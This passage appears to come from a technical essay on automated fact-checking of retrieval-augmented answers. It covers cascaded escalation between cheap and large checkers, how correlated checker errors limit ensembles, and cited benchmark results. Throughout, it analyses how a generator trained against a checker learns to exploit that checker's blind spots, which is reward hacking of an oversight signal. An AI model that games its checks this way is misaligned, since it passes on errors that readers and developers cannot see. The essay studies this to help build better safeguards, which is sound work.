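| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1,300 | 200 | Escalate |
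| Below 0.1 | 200 | 240 | Reject |

The small checker costs $0.05 per thousand claims and the large one costs $9. Running the small checker on 10,000 claims and escalating 15 percent of them to the large one costs $14, compared with $90 for sending everything to the large one. If the large checker catches 90 percent of the unsupported claims it sees, it misses 20. The small checker passes another 60 without escalating them, so 80 reach readers. If the large checker reviewed every claim and caught the same share, 50 would reach readers.

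Sixty of those 80 errors never reached the large model, because the small checker was confident that they were supported. If f is the share of unsupported claims that the small checker confidently accepts, g the share it escalates, and m the share of escalated ones that the second stage misses, then:

Share of unsupported claims accepted = f + g × m

In this case, it is 0.12 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.16, and even a perfect second stage could not bring it below 0.12. The same limit applies if the second stage is a person, who would have to read 1,500 claims to find 200 errors.

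Training a generator on the small checker's score makes this worse. Suppose training pushes half of the 200 doubtful errors above 0.9. The number of errors that reach readers rises from 80 to 170 (160 + 10), but the developer sees fewer doubtful claims and a slightly lower bill. To notice, the developer would have to audit a random sample of confidently accepted claims. A careful review of 500 of them would find about four errors before the training and about ten after it.

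Escalation also depends on the checker being less confident when it is wrong. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested this on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. They work for an AI company, CustomGPT.ai, and combined Jev, a cheap commercial checker, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

| | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
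| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Jev, with escalation | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

Escalation matched the large model's accuracy at a third of the price but let through more errors. Judging by the cost, Jev escalated about 32 percent of claims. Escalating the same share at random was just as accurate, and by my calculation would have reduced false acceptances to about 20.3 percent. Jev's confidence therefore did little to identify its mistakes, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

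A strict threshold can work better. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) let an NLI model settle a claim only if its confidence was at least 0.99. The NLI model settled about 40 percent of 659 claims from the FEVER fact-checking dataset, and the combined system scored 94.0 percent, compared with 93.3 percent for the large model alone. When the NLI model's confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, it was right only about 68 percent of the time, so the 0.9 cutoff in the example above would have been far too lenient.

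Developers can also use human labels to set the threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for judges that choose the better of two responses. It estimates a judge's confidence by prompting it with examples from several annotators and measuring how much its answers agree. It then uses a labelled sample to set thresholds that guarantee, with a chosen probability, a minimum rate of agreement with people. On one set of chatbot comparisons, the system judged 79 percent of the cases and agreed with people on over 80 percent of those. Two cheaper models handled 88 percent of the judged cases, and GPT-4 handled the rest.

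A guarantee of overall agreement would be too weak for entailment, because if most claims are supported, a checker could meet it by accepting everything. The guarantee should limit the share of unsupported claims that the checker accepts. The developer would also need new labels after retraining the generator.

### Adding a second checker

If a second checker scores every claim, it can also catch errors that the first confidently accepted. Rathmayr and colleagues compared this with escalating only the uncertain responses on RAGTruth. Averaging LettuceDetect's scores with those of their activation-based classifier raised AUC from 0.864 to 0.924. Escalating to the classifier raised AUC by only 0.019 to 0.029 and lowered F1, though the first stage handled about 54 percent of responses by itself.

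The benefit depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 20 percent of unsupported claims, and the pipeline accepts a claim only if both do. If φ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

0.2² + φ × 0.2 × 0.8

If two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors, both will miss 4 percent when their mistakes are independent (φ = 0), 12 percent when the correlation is 0.5, and 20 percent when their mistakes are identical. The difference matters even more if a developer has trained the generator against the first checker until only the errors that checker misses remain. The second checker would then catch 80 percent of the remaining errors with independent mistakes, 40 percent at a correlation of 0.5, and none with identical mistakes.

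Adding a backup checker that differs only slightly from the first isn't enough. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on Adversarial NLI with different seeds. The resulting checkers were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one checker was used as a reward model to pick the best of several outputs, checkers from the same pretraining run also overrated the choice, while those from different runs scored it lower.

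Combining five checkers with different pretraining gave a better reward than any single checker or five with the same pretraining. But reward hacking persisted, and summarisers trained for factual consistency still wrote summaries that were too short. Adding more entailment checkers would not fix this, because none of them measures coverage. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that, in general, averaging more reward models removes their independent errors, but the generator still learns to satisfy any bias they share.

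MiniCheck, FactCG and FaithLens share some training data, so they may accept many of the same errors. A better second checker would come from another model family and be trained on separately collected human labels. The developer should also keep one checker out of the generator's training, including decisions about which version of the generator to keep. Otherwise the generator is gradually selected to pass that checker too.

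Using a separate model to check answers can help even if it is no larger than the model that writes them. *VeriCite* (2025) found that answers were less accurate and citations were worse when a language model verified its own answers than when a separate NLI model of similar size verified them. Replacing the NLI model with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 improved the answers only slightly. The comparison used only 200 questions.

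### Grounding checks in use

Checkers don't necessarily come with these safeguards. Bespoke Labs' documentation presents MiniCheck as a component that returns a single support score in about 200 milliseconds on one GPU. It describes no escalation or second checker, so developers who use MiniCheck have to add those themselves.

Independent tests show how much depends on that work. Rathmayr and colleagues ran the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck on 2,700 RAGTruth responses and got an AUC of 0.663 overall and 0.49 to 0.61 on the separate tasks. These scores are far below the 0.950 that *MuninAI* reported for question answering. One likely reason is that Rathmayr's team appears to have scored each response as a whole, whereas MiniCheck is designed for single sentences. MiniCheck also scored so low in tests by Do Rosario and Atef that they suspected their own setup and left it out of their comparison.

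Vectara's HHEM did no better in *RAGScope* (2026), with an AUC of 0.655 on RAGTruth. ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure, scored 0.792. HHEM's input was limited to 512 tokens, which may have left out the evidence. Pooling the tasks may also have helped ROUGE-L, because the tasks differ in how often responses contain errors and in how much wording the responses share with the source.

All these tests measured single checkers on responses from generators not trained to pass them. They can't show how reliable a complete system, with escalation and a second checker, would be with a generator trained to pass its checks.
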